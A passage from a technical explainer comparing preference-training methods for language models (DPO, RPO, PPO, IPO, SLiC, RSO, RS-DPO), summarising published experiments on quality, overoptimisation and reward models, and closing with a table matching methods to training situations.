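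In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter models, RPO kept the probability of the preferred answers notably higher than plain DPO did. The gains in quality were smaller. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other, but with 150 examples each, the margin of error is about 8 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DPO alone raised the length-corrected win rate from 7.2% to 21.2% for the first model and from 8.4% to 15.4% for the second. RPO raised these rates further, to 23.3% and 15.5%. The supervised term looks like an easy safeguard against preferred answers losing probability, but on this evidence it doesn't improve quality much.

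Im and colleagues object that a supervised term raises the preferred answer's probability even when it has not fallen. They instead penalise changes in the two answers' combined probability, after a correction for length. In the café example, without that correction, the combined probability of A and B falls from 0.80 to 0.70 under the first policy and to 0.14 under the second, so the penalty would again fall mainly on the second. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks.

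### Head-to-head comparisons

The original 2023 experiments favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on the Reddit comparisons released by Stiennon and colleagues. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, based on 272 responses. For the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the researchers also asked which summary was more concise, and 47% when they didn't. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

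The quality of the PPO runs is uncertain. On a dialogue task, Rafailov and colleagues could find no prompt or sampling temperature at which a public PPO model beat the base model. They instead used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better.

Xu and colleagues put more effort into tuning PPO. They trained on much larger batches, rescaled the advantages, and slowly updated the reference model toward the policy. These changes raised the share of introductory programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts from 18.0% to 44.4%. The supervised model solved 38.6%, so a test of only the untuned version would have suggested that PPO hurts performance. Tuning made little difference on dialogue, where an independent reward model scored untuned PPO at 0.706 and tuned PPO at 0.718, both well above DPO's 0.611.

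Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B with each method on each of five preference data sets and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks, including ones for mathematics, coding, safety and following instructions.

| Study | Task and model size | Judge | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues (2023) | Reddit summaries, 6 billion | GPT-4, against human-written summaries | 61% | 57% |
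| Xu and colleagues | Dialogue, 7 billion | GPT-4, directly (28% ties) | 30% | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | Competition programming, 34 billion | Test cases | 0% | 22.4% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Average over five data sets, 13 billion | 11 benchmarks | 57.7 | 58.4 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five data sets on which Ivison and colleagues compared them, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. On average, it scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from one data set, the Arena votes, which lowered DPO's safety score much more than PPO's. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm, since DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 data sets.

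Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B. They write in one sentence that DPO performed better, but they report averages of 64.1 for DPO and 64.9 for PPO, or 65.8 for PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

The programming result is the most striking but the least relevant to human ratings, because the reward came from test cases rather than a model of human preferences. For open-ended tasks, well-tuned PPO probably has a modest advantage. The size of that advantage today is unknown, because all of these models date from 2024 or earlier and two of the comparisons rely on GPT-4's judgments.

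### Why a reward model might help

It is surprising that a reward model can help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that fitting one can only lose information from the comparisons, and that sampling from the policy can't create new information.

PPO may do better than DPO because it trains on fresh samples. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, which look less like the policy's own as training goes on. Xu and colleagues tested a repeated version of DPO, in which the model writes new answers and a reward model labels them. This raised the independent score on dialogue from 0.611 to 0.678, nearly two thirds of the way to PPO's 0.718.

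DPO still did poorly on programming when it was given fresh samples. After repeated DPO, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 34.2% of introductory problems, down from 38.6%, even though labelling its answers with test cases was almost perfectly accurate. However, some of the preferred answers weren't the model's own, because the researchers sampled only five programs per problem and used a solution from the data set when all five failed.

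Swamy and colleagues examined several hypotheses and found most support for the one that judging an answer is simpler than writing one on many tasks. Checking that a poem has fourteen lines and rhymes where it should takes much less skill than writing it. A simple reward model can learn the check from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward model, a much smaller set than all the policies DPO could reach. If this is right, the information lost in the reward model matters less than the benefit of the narrower search, and a reward model should help least on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

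A reward model can also score answers to prompts that nobody has rated. Ivison and colleagues therefore trained a language model on prompts from a school-mathematics data set without new labels. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, its score on the data set's test rose from 46% to 62%. Smaller reward models made poor use of unfamiliar prompts. Even with the 70-billion-parameter reward model, adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mix didn't improve the overall average.

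### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Training without a reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. In their 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each, they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. With weak constraints, models often performed best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

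The formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fit them about as well.

The three methods differ in what they do once the preferred answer is clearly ahead. Let g be the gap between the two implicit rewards:

| Method | Loss for one comparison | Effect of widening a gap that is already above 1 |
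|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(g) | The loss keeps falling |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − g) | The loss stays at zero |
| IPO | (g − 1)² | The loss rises |

If all the ratings of a pair agree, DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the two answers' relative probabilities, whatever the value of β. IPO sets a target for that gap and penalises exceeding it. IPO stayed closer to the reference model and was less prone to overoptimisation, with little or no overoptimisation in the largest model. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once under all three losses.

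Length was an obvious possible cause, since DPO tends to exaggerate a bias towards long answers. Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length when they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The curve shifted but still rose and fell, and where the policy had moved only a little, the corrected version did worse than the ordinary one. So length can't be the only feature that direct training exploits.

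The usual training measures don't help a team decide when to stop DPO training. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. The team therefore needs to save several versions of the model during the first pass through the data and have people compare them, much as it would with reinforcement learning.

### Letting a reward model choose the pairs

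Some methods keep the reward model but replace reinforcement learning with DPO. The developer samples answers from the supervised model, scores them with the reward model, uses the scores to pair better answers with worse ones, and trains on the pairs. These pairs compare text similar to the policy's own output, and the sampling is finished before training begins.

Statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO, 2023) samples answers in the proportions that the best policy under the KL penalty would produce. It accepts an answer with probability exp((score − highest score)/β). At β = 1, it accepts every C, 37% of Bs and 14% of As. Since the supervised model writes A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the accepted answers are 18% A, 29% B and 53% C, the same proportions as the best policy's. The reward model then labels pairs of accepted answers. With a much smaller β, RSO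 accepts almost nothing except the top answer.

RS-DPO (2024) keeps only pairs whose scores differ by more than a threshold. A high threshold protects against small errors in the scores, but not large ones. In the café example, a threshold of 1.5 leaves only the pair of C and A. This removes the mistaken ranking of C above B, because their scores differ by only 1, but the policy still learns to favour C over A and gets no signal that B is good.

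Xu and colleagues' repeated DPO belongs to the same family. On the safety task, 86.7% of answers were safe after one round and 99.7% after two, making them as safe as PPO's. The answers remained much less helpful than PPO's, and further rounds hardly improved their helpfulness.

### What developers have published

Developers of open models adopted DPO quickly. Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the early models trained with it, and Im and colleagues cite the 2024 Llama 3 and OLMo reports as evidence that direct methods work in post-training despite their faults. Llama 3, however, used both approaches. Meta fitted a reward model and used it to select answers for supervised fine-tuning, then ran DPO with an added supervised loss on the preferred answers.

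Tülu 3 (2024) used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, and Olmo 3 followed the same pattern in 2025. Other developers have kept using reinforcement learning for preferences, for example on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 and on Rufus-Air and Beam in 2026.

These choices are weak evidence about which method gives the best answers, since developers also consider cost and what their software already supports. But they do show that a team rarely has to choose only one method. It can run DPO first at little extra expense, because a reward model would need the same comparisons anyway, and then see whether reinforcement learning improves on it.

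### Matching the method to the task

| Situation | What to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 1,000 examples in all | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | Demonstrations alone worked best at this size in Raghavendra and colleagues' tests |
| A fixed set of comparisons, open-ended requests, little computing power | DPO with a small supervised loss, saving several versions | PPO's average lead in Ivison and colleagues' tests was 0.7 points |
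| Comparisons of some other model's answers | Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then DPO | A similar step raised safe answers from 55.4% to 71.8% for Xu and colleagues |
| A well-tested reward model, but no capacity for reinforcement learning | DPO on pairs the reward model chooses, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The policy learns from answers like its own, sampled in advance |
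| Many unrated prompts and ample computing power | A reward model with RLOO, GRPO or PPO | The reward model can score new answers throughout training |
| Raters available throughout the project | Either approach in rounds, with new comparisons of the latest answers | Old comparisons become less informative as the policy changes |
| Answers that a program can check | Reinforcement learning on the program's verdicts | No learned reward is needed, and DPO did badly on hard programming problems |
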